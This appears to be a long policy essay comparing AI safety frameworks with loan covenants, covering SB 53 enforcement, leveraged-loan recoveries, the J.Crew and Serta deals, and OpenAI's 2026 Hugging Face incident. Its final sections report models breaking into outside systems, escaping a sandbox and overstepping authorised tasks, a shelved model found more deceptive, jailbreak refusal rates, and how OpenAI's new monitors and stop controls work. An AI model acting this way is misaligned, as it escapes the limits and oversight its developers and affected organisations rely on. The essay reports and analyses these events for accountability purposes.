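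The accusation made in September 2026 requires less interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, and in it committed to rating each new model from one to three in four areas of risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings. OpenAI could owe at most $12 million if each of the twelve missing ratings counted as a violation, or $3 million if each release counted as one.

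OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't assess the danger of losing control of a model. OpenAI might also argue that it promised only to assign the ratings, not to publish them. But when a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its assessments under its framework, and their results. On the published facts, this looks like the stronger of the Midas Project's two cases.

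California then sued OpenAI in November over a separate matter, its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation in August, and his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded documents on 29 September. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both far older than SB 53.

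Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it strictly controlled such experiments, but that it had missed signs its models were escaping and had not followed its own internal policies. He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) included no response from OpenAI, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

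The choice of laws may reflect what each one offers. SB 53 only allows a fine when a developer breaks its framework. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would affect the company far more than a $1 million fine. He can also argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading without finding a broken promise in a particular document. A breach of SB 53 could form part of an unfair competition case, because unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice.

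Even the state has had difficulty getting evidence. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Marlow, by contrast, would breach its loan agreement just by ceasing to send its lenders the accounts.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require an annual independent audit, which no other state required when the governor signed the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier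 AI* (2026).

The audits could do more than another fine of similar size, because an auditor could ask to see a company's records. The Midas Project had to work from published reports, so it could only guess which model Google was running.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have legal duties to manage risk. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. So the EU has more say than California over what the framework contains. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent would be $600 million (the third row of the table of fines). But the fine is for breaking the Act, and a developer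 that departs from its own framework hasn't necessarily broken the Act.

None of these bodies has the powers that the US Food and Drug Administration has over medical devices. The agency reviews a device before it is sold and can later order a recall or withdraw its approval, so Rost rates accountability for devices as strong. The American state laws also may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher writes that the recommendation did not require safety frameworks in their place.

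### Promises as statements to customers and investors

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. It would need to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. A false claim about privacy fits that description well, but one about weapons safeguards fits it less well, because the people at risk are mostly not customers and a customer might have bought the product anyway.

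Securities law will matter more once developers such as Anthropic list their shares. Investors can then sue if a company makes a false statement about something important and they lose money when the truth comes out. The damages can be far larger than $1 million. But this law protects only investors' money, so a developer that announced it was dropping a safeguard would not be liable under it if its shares rose on the news, even if the decision endangered other people.

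Both kinds of law punish false statements more readily than unfulfilled intentions. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend writing "We aim to test our models appropriately" rather than "We test every model before release," because the first can hardly be false and courts often treat such language as too vague for anyone to rely on.

### Two frameworks for one company

Something like this seems to have happened already. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep one document to meet legal requirements and another for their voluntary commitments.

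| | Voluntary document | Legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before SB 53 took effect |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 |

Gallagher describes Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She finds it telling that Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, did not submit the policy it already had. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements", while its new document applies the relevant parts to specific rules.

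Companies and regulators both have reasonable grounds for the split. A company may want to try an ambitious safeguard without risking a penalty if it fails, and regulators in California and Brussels want information in a set form. But a reader of the voluntary document may assume that it is legally enforceable.

The split may protect the companies less than they expect. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the voluntary documents fit that description. An attorney general could argue that a developer has to comply with both documents. The law also forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore be liable for describing a safeguard in its voluntary policy that it knew it wasn't using.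 Nobody seems to have tried either argument in court.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

Anthropic's two documents are the best evidence that companies promise less when a commitment will be legally binding. Anthropic already had a detailed policy, but when the law was about to make a framework binding, it wrote a less demanding one. The fine alone can hardly explain the difference. Anthropic more likely worried about lawsuits, bad publicity or losing the freedom to revise its policy quickly.

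The law is a less convincing explanation for why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. Anthropic did so two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law.

OpenAI's documents partly support the opposite conclusion. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its legal document covers harmful manipulation, along with loss of control. The EU's code probably required this, since it mentions manipulation and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't. The ratings from one to three were also specific enough for a watchdog to notice that they were missing. That is good for accountability, but it gives OpenAI a reason to write a vaguer version next time.

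In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have been trying to repair its reputation. The request also fits the argument from competition, since a tougher law would bind OpenAI's rivals too.

Loan contracts are fully enforceable, yet they have to define terms such as EBITDA precisely and at great length, because lenders and borrowers want different things and each side checks the other's wording. If Marlow wrote its own covenant and had to pay a fine for breaking it, it would probably promise to keep its debt at a "prudent" level. Enforcement seems to make promises vaguer when the company that would pay the penalty also writes the terms.

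Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who now works at OpenAI, has defended leaving the terms to developers. He thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose good standards, and that engineers should lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details but doubts that the companies should. She points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. She also thinks audits will achieve little without such standards, because a company can design its own framework to be easy to pass.

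A legislature could let developers choose the tests but require them to state, for every threshold, which result would count as crossing it and which safeguard would follow. A developer could still set a lenient limit, as some private lenders do, but outsiders could see that it was lenient and when the company had exceeded it. Ziosi and her co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it puts SB 53 into practice. One of the co-authors now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the incident reports.

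## What lenders recovered after terms were loosened

A lender that gives up a covenant may lose nothing if the borrower stays healthy. Any loss comes later, when a borrower that would once have breached a covenant stops paying instead. Enough covenant-lite borrowers have now defaulted for analysts to compare what lenders recovered with and without a quarterly test. In most of these comparisons, lenders recovered less without the test, but it is much harder to show that the missing covenant was the reason.

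### What Marlow is worth at each date

Buyers often price a company like Marlow as a multiple of its EBITDA. Suppose that after Marlow loses its large customer and its EBITDA drops to 80 million dollars, a buyer would pay 7 times that figure, or 560 million. Marlow owes 500 million, so a sale would repay the lenders in full and leave the owner with 60 million.

With a covenant-lite loan, the lenders can't demand anything at that point. Marlow goes on paying 45 million a year in interest, partly by putting off repairs, and loses more customers. Eventually its EBITDA falls to 50 million. The 5 million left after interest doesn't cover tax and essential equipment, so Marlow misses a payment. Buyers now offer only 6 times EBITDA because the business is shrinking.

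| | When a covenant would have been breached | When Marlow misses a payment |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 80 million | 50 million |
| Value of the business | 7 × 80 = 560 million | 6 × 50 = 300 million |
| Debt | 500 million | 500 million |
| Share lenders would recover, before legal costs | 100% | 60% |

Lower earnings account for 210 million of the 260 million fall in value, and the lower multiple accounts for the rest. The delay also weakens the lenders' bargaining position. At the earlier date the owner has a 60 million stake to protect, and so has good reason to put in the 20 million that would bring the ratio back to 6.0. By the time Marlow misses a payment, that stake is worthless and the owner has little reason to put in anything.

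An early breach would not necessarily have helped the lenders. *When Are Financial Covenants Relevant?* (Davydenko, Elkamhi and Salerno, 2020) argues that lenders to highly indebted companies may do better by ignoring a breach. By demanding repayment, Marlow's lenders might push the company into bankruptcy. If bankruptcy used up 15 percent of its value, the lenders would receive 476 million.

If the lenders waived the breach, the owner would keep a stake worth perhaps 70 million. That is a little more than 60 million because the owner gains from any recovery but can't lose more than its stake. The lenders' loan would then be worth 490 million, more than the 476 million they would get by enforcing the covenant. On this argument, a covenant that lenders would never enforce is worth nothing to them.

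The simplest version of the argument rules out renegotiation, but real lenders renegotiate most breaches. In this example, bankruptcy would cost the lenders 14 million and the owner all 70 million. An owner with that much to lose may agree to put in 20 million even if it doubts the lenders would carry out their threat. This fits Nini and colleagues' finding that lenders almost always waived breaches but charged for the waivers.

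### From forecasts to the first defaults

*Cov-lite will lead to lower recoveries* summarises one of the first estimates, by S&P, which expected recovery rates on covenant-lite loans to be about 8 to 14 percent lower than for equivalent borrowers with full maintenance covenants. For example, if lenders recovered 80 percent on a loan with full covenants, they would recover roughly 69 to 74 percent on an equivalent covenant-lite loan. Analysts had very few covenant-lite defaults to check this estimate against.

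The downturn after the 2008 crisis didn't confirm the forecast. S&P Global Ratings' *Leveraged Finance* (2018) notes that data from that period showed no extra recovery risk for covenant-lite loans. But there were few defaults to count, and people in the market generally thought that the companies able to borrow without covenants in those years were stronger than average.

By 2017 weaker companies were also borrowing on these looser terms. In *Weak structures of cov-lite loans* (2017), Moody's predicted that lenders would recover just over 60 percent on recent first-lien loans, which have the first claim on a borrower's collateral. The long-term average was 85 percent. Moody's expected similar recoveries with or without maintenance covenants, because both groups of borrowers had almost the same amount of junior debt to absorb losses first. It thought covenants would still help by warning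 lenders that a default was coming.

Fitch, another rating agency, then compared loans that had defaulted in 2016. LSTA (2018), the trade association for the American loan market, reported the results. Thirty days after default, covenant-lite loans traded at 64 percent of face value and loans with full covenants at 83 percent. By the time the companies left bankruptcy, the order had reversed, with covenant-lite loans at 82 percent and the others at 63.

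Many of the 2016 defaulters were energy companies and retailers, whose loans fell sharply in price during the slump. These companies typically had a separate loan with covenants, secured on assets such as inventory or oil reserves. Lenders on that loan ranked ahead of the covenant-lite lenders and could take much of the company's value. The comparison reverses within one set of defaults, so it can't support much of a conclusion about covenants.

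S&P's first direct comparison covered 17 covenant-lite loans and 11 with maintenance covenants, all of which had defaulted since the crisis. Lenders recovered an average of 71.6 percent on the covenant-lite loans and 82.2 percent on the others (LSTA, 2018). They recovered close to full value on two of the 11 loans with covenants, to Colt Defense and Aspect Software. Without those two, the average for loans with covenants would be about 78 percent, and the gap would shrink from 10.6 percentage points to less than 7.

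S&P also suggested how covenants might raise recoveries. The extra interest lenders charge for a waiver may make a struggling company default sooner, while it is still earning more, so there is more value left to divide. On this account, the covenant protects lenders even if it makes the company more likely to fail.

### Moody's figures and the expected loss

The most recent comparison, from Moody's, covers 31 bankruptcies and 48 distressed exchanges, deals in which a troubled borrower avoids bankruptcy by giving its lenders less than it promised. Moody's counts a loan as covenant-lite if it has no quarterly financial test, or has one that applies only once the company has borrowed heavily on its credit line. According to InvestmentNews, lenders recovered an average of 57 percent on first-lien covenant-lite loans between 2023 and mid-2025, compared with 66 percent on those with maintenance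 covenants.

| Defaults covered | Covenant-lite | With maintenance covenants |
|---|---|---|
| Fitch, 2016, price 30 days after default | 64% | 83% |
| Fitch, 2016, price on leaving bankruptcy | 82% | 63% |
| S&P, after the 2008 crisis, 28 loans | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Moody's, long-term average | 64% | 75% |
| Moody's, 2023 to mid-2025 | 57% | 66% |

A lender's expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the loan it would lose. In the latest Moody's sample, lenders lost 43 percent of a defaulted covenant-lite loan and 34 percent of a defaulted loan with covenants. If 5 percent of each kind default in a year, the expected losses are 2.15 percent and 1.7 percent. The difference of 0.45 percentage points comes to 2.25 million dollars a year on a loan the size of Marlow's.

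| Yearly default rate | Expected loss, covenant-lite | Expected loss, with covenants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.86% | 0.68% | 0.18 points |
| 5% | 2.15% | 1.70% | 0.45 points |
| 10% | 4.30% | 3.40% | 0.90 points |

Birch first charged an extra quarter of a percentage point for leaving out Marlow's covenant. That would cover the increase in expected loss only if fewer than about 2.8 percent of loans defaulted each year. After Alder copied the offer, the funds that bought the loan received nothing for the extra risk.

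This calculation uses the same default rate for both kinds of loan. If just under 4 percent of covenant-lite loans defaulted, compared with 5 percent of covenanted loans, the expected losses would be equal. So a lender can't judge which loan is safer from the recovery rate alone.

### Did the missing covenant cause the lower recovery?

Only seven loans in Moody's sample had strong covenants. If one of the seven had returned 30 percent instead of 100, their average would have fallen by 10 points, more than the gap between the two groups. The number may be small partly because companies with strong covenants default less, which would count in their favor, but it mostly reflects how few such loans are left.

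Recoveries have fallen both on covenant-lite loans and on loans that kept quarterly tests. The latest average is 7 points below Moody's long-term figure for covenant-lite loans and 9 points below it for the others. Losing the tests can't directly explain the drop on loans that kept them. Inflation and higher interest rates hurt both groups, and many private equity firms had loaded their companies with too much debt.

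Covenant-lite loans also go to different borrowers. Badoer, Emin and James (2023), in *Contracting Costs, Covenant-Lite Lending, and Reputational Capital*, studied leveraged loans from 2005 to 2018 and found that covenant-lite and covenanted term loans of equal priority had similar recovery rates after bankruptcy. They also found that covenant-lite loans for buyouts and acquisitions had interest rates 0.43 to 0.65 percentage points lower than covenanted loans to companies with the same credit rating. Lenders would be unlikely to accept both less interest and a higher expected loss unless they thought these borrowers were safer in some way the rating missed.

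Badoer and colleagues think the missing factor is the reputation that private equity owners need to protect because they borrow often. The average private equity firm in their data arranged 1.89 leveraged loan deals a year, compared with 0.52 for a company without a private equity owner. When more of a private equity firm's funds performed badly, or more of its companies had defaulted, its later deals were less likely to be covenant-lite. Some of the tests compared the same firm at different times, so permanent differences between firms can't explain those results.

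This seems to conflict with the modest extra interest that Ivashina and Vallée found for weak terms, but they looked at exemptions throughout the contract, while Badoer and colleagues looked only at whether it had a maintenance covenant. A bigger limitation is that the reputation study's data end in 2018, before most of the deals in which private equity owners have turned one group of lenders against another.

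Collateral can account for part of the gap too. Davydenko and colleagues, using data from Moody's, found that covenant-lite loans were no more likely to default than covenanted loans to companies with similar debt. Lenders recovered less on average on the covenant-lite loans, but the covenanted loans had much better collateral. Once the researchers adjusted for collateral, the remaining difference was not statistically significant, though small samples make a real difference hard to detect.

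Junior debt may affect first-lien lenders' recovery more than any covenant does. If all 500 million of Marlow's debt ranks equally and the business is worth 300 million, every lender recovers 60 percent. If 150 million of the debt is junior, with the same business and covenant tests, the first-lien lenders are owed 350 million and recover 86 percent, while the junior lenders get nothing.

LSTA figures from January 2018 show that lenders recovered an average of 93 percent when three-quarters of a company's debt ranked below their loan, and 69 percent when a quarter or less did. In large buyouts, the share of junior debt fell from 35 percent in 2007 to 22 percent in 2017, over the same years that covenants disappeared. Simply comparing old and new loans would therefore overstate the losses caused by missing covenants, because thinner junior debt caused some of them.

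A delay doesn't always reduce what lenders get back. De la Bastide and Wagner point out that companies were worth more two years after the 2008 crisis than during it, so lenders whose borrowers defaulted later could recover more. Where banks had no covenant to give them a say, some private equity owners also persuaded bondholders to accept less than they were owed, which left more for the banks. If Marlow's customer returned after a year, Marlow's lenders would be glad they hadn't forced a sale. Recovery data leave out every company that survived, whether because someone intervened or because no one did.

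The evidence makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that quarterly tests raise recoveries by a few percentage points. Lenders have exact figures for dozens of defaults and still can't isolate the effect of one missing covenant. Doing so for a loosened AI safeguard would be even harder.

### J.Crew moves its brand

Lenders can also lose money through gaps in the covenants that remain. In a liability management transaction, a troubled borrower uses loose contract terms to rearrange its debts, often favouring some lenders over others. J.Crew made one common version famous with a deal over its brand trademarks, which it began in December 2016.

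J.Crew transferred the trademarks to an "unrestricted subsidiary", a company that it owned but that the loan contract's restrictions didn't cover. Such a subsidiary can borrow against the assets it receives, and its new lenders have first claim on them. This kind of transfer is called a drop-down. A borrower can make one without its lenders' consent if the contract's exemptions are large enough, according to *U.S. Liability Management Transactions* (2026), a survey by Covenant Review, a firm that analyses loan contracts.

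Marlow could do the same with its packaging patents. Suppose the patents account for 100 million of the 300 million that the business is worth after its decline. Marlow moves them to a new subsidiary, which borrows 80 million against them. Marlow then uses the money to cover another year of losses. If the rest of the business holds its value, the old lenders can collect at most 220 million, a recovery of 44 percent instead of 60.

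Although a quarterly test wouldn't have prohibited this transfer, a breach at 6.25 would have let Marlow's lenders act first, for instance by waiving the breach only if Marlow agreed not to move the patents. With a covenant-lite loan, Marlow can plan the transfer while its lenders have no right to demand anything.

### Serta's lenders divide

In 2020 the mattress maker Serta Simmons Bedding used a different method, an uptier, in which some lenders move ahead of others who used to rank equally with them. Serta had borrowed 1.95 billion dollars in 2016. The contract required any lender that received more than its share of a payment to share the benefit by buying part of the other lenders' loans for cash at face value. A majority of lenders couldn't remove this protection by itself, but the contract exempted "open market purchases" of the loans.

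Mayer Brown's *Serta Simmons Bedding* (2026) reports that lenders holding $992 million of the remaining $1,887 million exchanged their loans for $734 million of new debt. They gave up about a quarter of what Serta owed them in return for being repaid well before the holders of the old loans. They also lent Serta $200 million in new money. Serta didn't invite the other lenders, who held $895 million, to take part. On the day the deal closed, the market price of the old loans was 25 cents on the dollar.

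The excluded lenders had themselves proposed a similar deal, a drop-down, to Serta, which responded by inviting competing bids. They later offered 30 million dollars to stop the majority's deal. They ended up as the victims partly because the majority won the bidding.

On 31 December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the exchange was not an open market purchase, because Serta had negotiated privately with lenders it chose instead of buying in a market generally open to different buyers and sellers. It sent the case back to a bankruptcy court in Texas, which held on 7 July 2026 that the majority lenders had broken the sharing rule.

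The judge calculated damages by working out what the excluded lenders would have had if the majority had shared. Their portion of the new debt was 895 ÷ 1,887 × 734, or 348 million. The majority should have paid them that amount in cash for an equal face value of their old loans.

| Excluded lenders' position, in millions of dollars | If the majority had shared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 348 | 0 |
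| Face value of old loans they still held | 547 | 895 |
| Value of those loans at 25 cents on the dollar | 137 | 224 |
| Cash plus loans | 485 | 224 |

The difference was 261 million dollars. Six years of interest at New York's 9 percent annual rate raised the total to about 400 million. Proskauer explains that each majority lender owed only its own portion. Serta owed nothing because its bankruptcy plan had cancelled the claims against it. Law360's *Invesco Funds Settle In Serta Uptier Ch. 11 Appeal* reports that funds managed by Invesco then reached a confidential settlement that ended their appeals.

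The appeals ruling did little to stop uptiers. Cleary Gottlieb points out in *The Fifth Circuit Pushes Back on Uptier Transactions in Serta* that it binds only the courts in one part of the country. The judges also didn't decide whether a majority may move other lenders down the order of repayment. Of the 47 liability management transactions that Covenant Review tracked in 2025, 37 included some form of uptier.

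Borrowers also found ways around the ruling. In a deal involving the company Better Health, the favoured lenders reportedly first agreed to a later repayment date, which put them in a separate class. They then exchanged that whole class for higher-ranking debt. Since everyone in the class received the same treatment, the lenders could argue that they had respected the sharing rule.

New contracts changed too, many of them in borrowers' favour. In 2025, 36 percent of new leveraged loans had wording designed to avoid the ruling, up from 23 percent in 2024. Lenders who accepted this wording gave up the protection that Serta's excluded lenders had just won in court. These figures predate the damages award, which may make majority lenders more cautious because it shows how much a failed uptier can cost them.

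Some lenders now protect themselves by signing cooperation agreements, in which they promise to negotiate only as a group. Borrowers have tried to ban these agreements in new loans, but investors have rejected nearly every attempt. Optimum Communications, a cable company, sued its lenders in November 2025. It alleges that their agreement is an illegal boycott by a group controlling about 88 percent of the American leveraged-finance market.

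### Who gets paid afterwards

Covenant Review counted four liability management transactions in 2019, 30 in 2023 and 49 in 2024. These transactions now make up most defaults on leveraged loans. In the year to 31 March 2026, they accounted for 3.3 percentage points of the 4.9 percent default rate, according to *Q1 LMT Covenant, Spread Changes Pre- and Post-Transaction, By the Numbers* (Miller, 2026). Lenders that take part usually get tighter terms in return.

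Fitch found that first-lien lenders to companies that left bankruptcy in 2024 recovered an average of 44 percent if the company had done such a deal before going bankrupt and 48 percent if it hadn't. In the first seven months of 2025, the averages were just over 9 percent and 58 percent. But the 9 percent covers only two companies, and Fitch attributed the low recoveries mainly to the companies' businesses rather than to the debt they had added.

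The averages conceal much larger differences between lenders to the same company.

| Company | Favoured lenders recovered | Lenders left behind recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond Sports | About 100% | 3.5% |
| Hornblower | 100% | 15.5% |
| Robertshaw | 100% | 3% or nothing, depending on rank |
| Mitel Networks | 9.8% on new money | Less than 1% |
| Casa Systems | 18% | 18% |

At Casa Systems, the lenders agreed during the bankruptcy to share equally. More often, the favoured group recovered much more than the others. Covenant Review's *Up-tiering Liquidity Management Transactions, Recoveries and Broader Context* cites an earlier Fitch comparison in which, after uptiers, lenders who moved up recovered roughly 50 cents on the dollar and those they overtook recovered roughly 10 cents. The evidence that these deals shift losses between lenders is therefore much stronger than the evidence that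 they increase the total loss.

These transactions might still benefit lenders as a whole if they gave companies time to recover, but many of the companies fail anyway. By January 2026, 37 of the 148 borrowers Covenant Review counted had gone bankrupt, and many of the others had done their deals only recently. The Edge Singapore reported that Chursin, an analyst at Moody's, put the chance of a later bankruptcy at about 50 percent. *Credit market maths seems not to add up* cites research with a higher figure, 86 percent within three years, but that also includes further defaults and restructurings.

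Repeated failures make the recovery data look better than the lenders' final results. If Marlow exchanged its loan for new debt worth 70 percent of the old, analysts could record a 70 percent recovery. If Marlow then failed and paid 40 percent of the new debt's value, the lenders would recover only 28 percent of their original loan, plus any interest paid in between.

JP Morgan found that first-lien lenders recovered an average of 44 percent in 2025, the lowest figure since at least 2008. Without liability management transactions, which raised the average by 9.5 percentage points, it would have been about 34.5 percent. Distressed exchanges also make up 48 of the 79 cases in Moody's comparison of covenant-lite and covenanted loans. If many of those companies default again, both of Moody's averages will overstate what lenders finally recover, and the gap between them could widen or disappear.

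## Recovery after an AI safeguard fails, and whether terms tighten again

Lenders can measure recovery as a percentage. If Marlow owes 500 million dollars and its business is worth 300 million, they get back 60 percent. The people harmed when an AI safeguard fails never lent the developer a fixed sum, so there is no equivalent percentage for them. For AI, recovery means how much of the harm people can still detect, stop, reverse or compensate. OpenAI had to determine this in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems.

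### Harm that developers can and can't undo

Recovery starts with detection, because nobody can stop a theft they haven't noticed. In the earlier hypothetical about Anthropic's limit on data leaving its systems, a thief copies a terabyte of model weights at 10 megabytes a second.

| Time until the developer stops the copying | Share of the weights copied |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6% |
| 12 hours | 43% |
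| 28 hours | 100% |
| 7 days | 100%, with more than five days to pass them on |

An incomplete copy is probably of little use, so a developer that cuts the connection within an hour has lost almost nothing. After 28 hours, when the copy is complete, the developer has permanently lost control of the model. It can warn the authorities and sue the thief, but it can't recall the copy. A developer that publishes its weights loses control in the same way at the first download. If it later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

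Loan recoveries, by contrast, fall gradually. If the value of Marlow's business falls by another 5 million, its lenders recover one percentage point less. They also cannot lose more than the amount they lent, plus interest and legal costs.

Compensation cannot repair every harm. Suppose a model's attack shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. The developer can pay 10 million dollars for repairs, and the hospital will be roughly where it was before. If a patient died during that week, the developer could pay the family too, but no payment would undo the death. An analyst could divide the money paid by a court's estimate of the damage and call the result a recovery rate, but that rate would not show the harm that nobody could repair. It would be more useful to report how long the harm went unnoticed, how long it took to stop, what damage remained, and how much of that damage someone paid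 for.

### OpenAI's incident and its response

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not released or named. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later. It has since deactivated the unnamed model.

The events that followed came quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
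|---|---|
| July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that its next model, Astra, may have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| By 18 August | It has paused some training for two weeks and begun rewriting its framework |
| 28 August | It restarts its large training run, which it had held back for longer |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical |
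| By 11 September | It has released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| September | It pauses training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escapes a sandbox |
| Late September | It shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the newest models meant for release. In mid-August, a significant number of other research tasks were still waiting for more secure systems.

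OpenAI also changed what it monitored. It had focused on models its staff used and on its leading training runs, and had left out some training and tests in which models could use tools. In the new system, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word), then pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

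By November OpenAI could also stop a model faster. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that the company can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

For other serious alerts, these targets add up to about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a full stop. In July, by comparison, OpenAI took a week to learn that something had happened. But the hour starts only when the detectors flag a problem, so the targets offer no protection against behaviour that goes undetected.

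The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the inference it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). If a training run takes 60 days and inference accounts for 40 days' worth of the computing, monitoring all of that inference would add about 8 days on the same machines. That delay is a little over half as long as the two-week pause, but it applies to every run.

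### Releasing a model that had crossed the line

In its first statement on Astra, OpenAI said a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

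Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over cybersecurity. But OpenAI released Astra within five weeks of announcing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough, much as lenders may waive a breach on tighter terms. OpenAI described two groups of safeguards for Astra, one against people misusing the model and one against the model acting without permission.

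| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a forbidden cybersecurity request that includes a jailbreak | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

The second test recreated the conditions of the July break-in and included a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Both models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. A result of zero is reassuring, but OpenAI built the test after learning what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

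At a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, 8.5 percent of attempts still get past the model itself. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone. The company uses other safeguards, including separate classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky. It also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

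OpenAI warned customers to expect false alarms. The monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems and tasks that have little to do with security. Griffin and colleagues counted false alarms in lending too, where healthy companies can breach strict covenants. Customers bear much of the disruption from OpenAI's monitor, so a rival with a less sensitive monitor could advertise fewer interruptions.

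### Did the tripwire work or act too late?

For Astra, the tripwire worked much as OpenAI had designed it. The company slowed development while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required this. The slowdown wasn't automatic, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets its leaders reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group.

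The tripwire did not help with the break-in, because the framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI had also underestimated the model that escaped and left it unmonitored. Similarly, if Marlow had missed a payment while its ratio was still 5.5, a limit of 6.0 would have given its lenders no warning.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the protections already on its public products in July would have prevented the break-in. If so, the main fault was a rule that required protections when customers used a model but not when the company ran its own experiments. Extending the protections to those experiments would probably have cost less than stopping training for two weeks.

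It is hard to know how strictly OpenAI would have treated Astra without the break-in a few weeks earlier. The isolated research systems and wider monitoring seem mostly a response to the break-in, and the restrictions on Astra's advanced abilities mostly a response to the threshold, but OpenAI cited both as reasons for the changes as a whole. A sceptic could reasonably say that OpenAI applied the framework strictly because of an embarrassing accident.

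The September pause suggests that the new controls were incomplete, though OpenAI was at least willing to stop again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The pause came within about five weeks of restarting the large run.

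Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

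A capability threshold might not have caught this, because it measures what a model can do and the problem was how the model behaved. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release, but weaker evidence that it would accept a long delay, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

### Lenders also become stricter after losses

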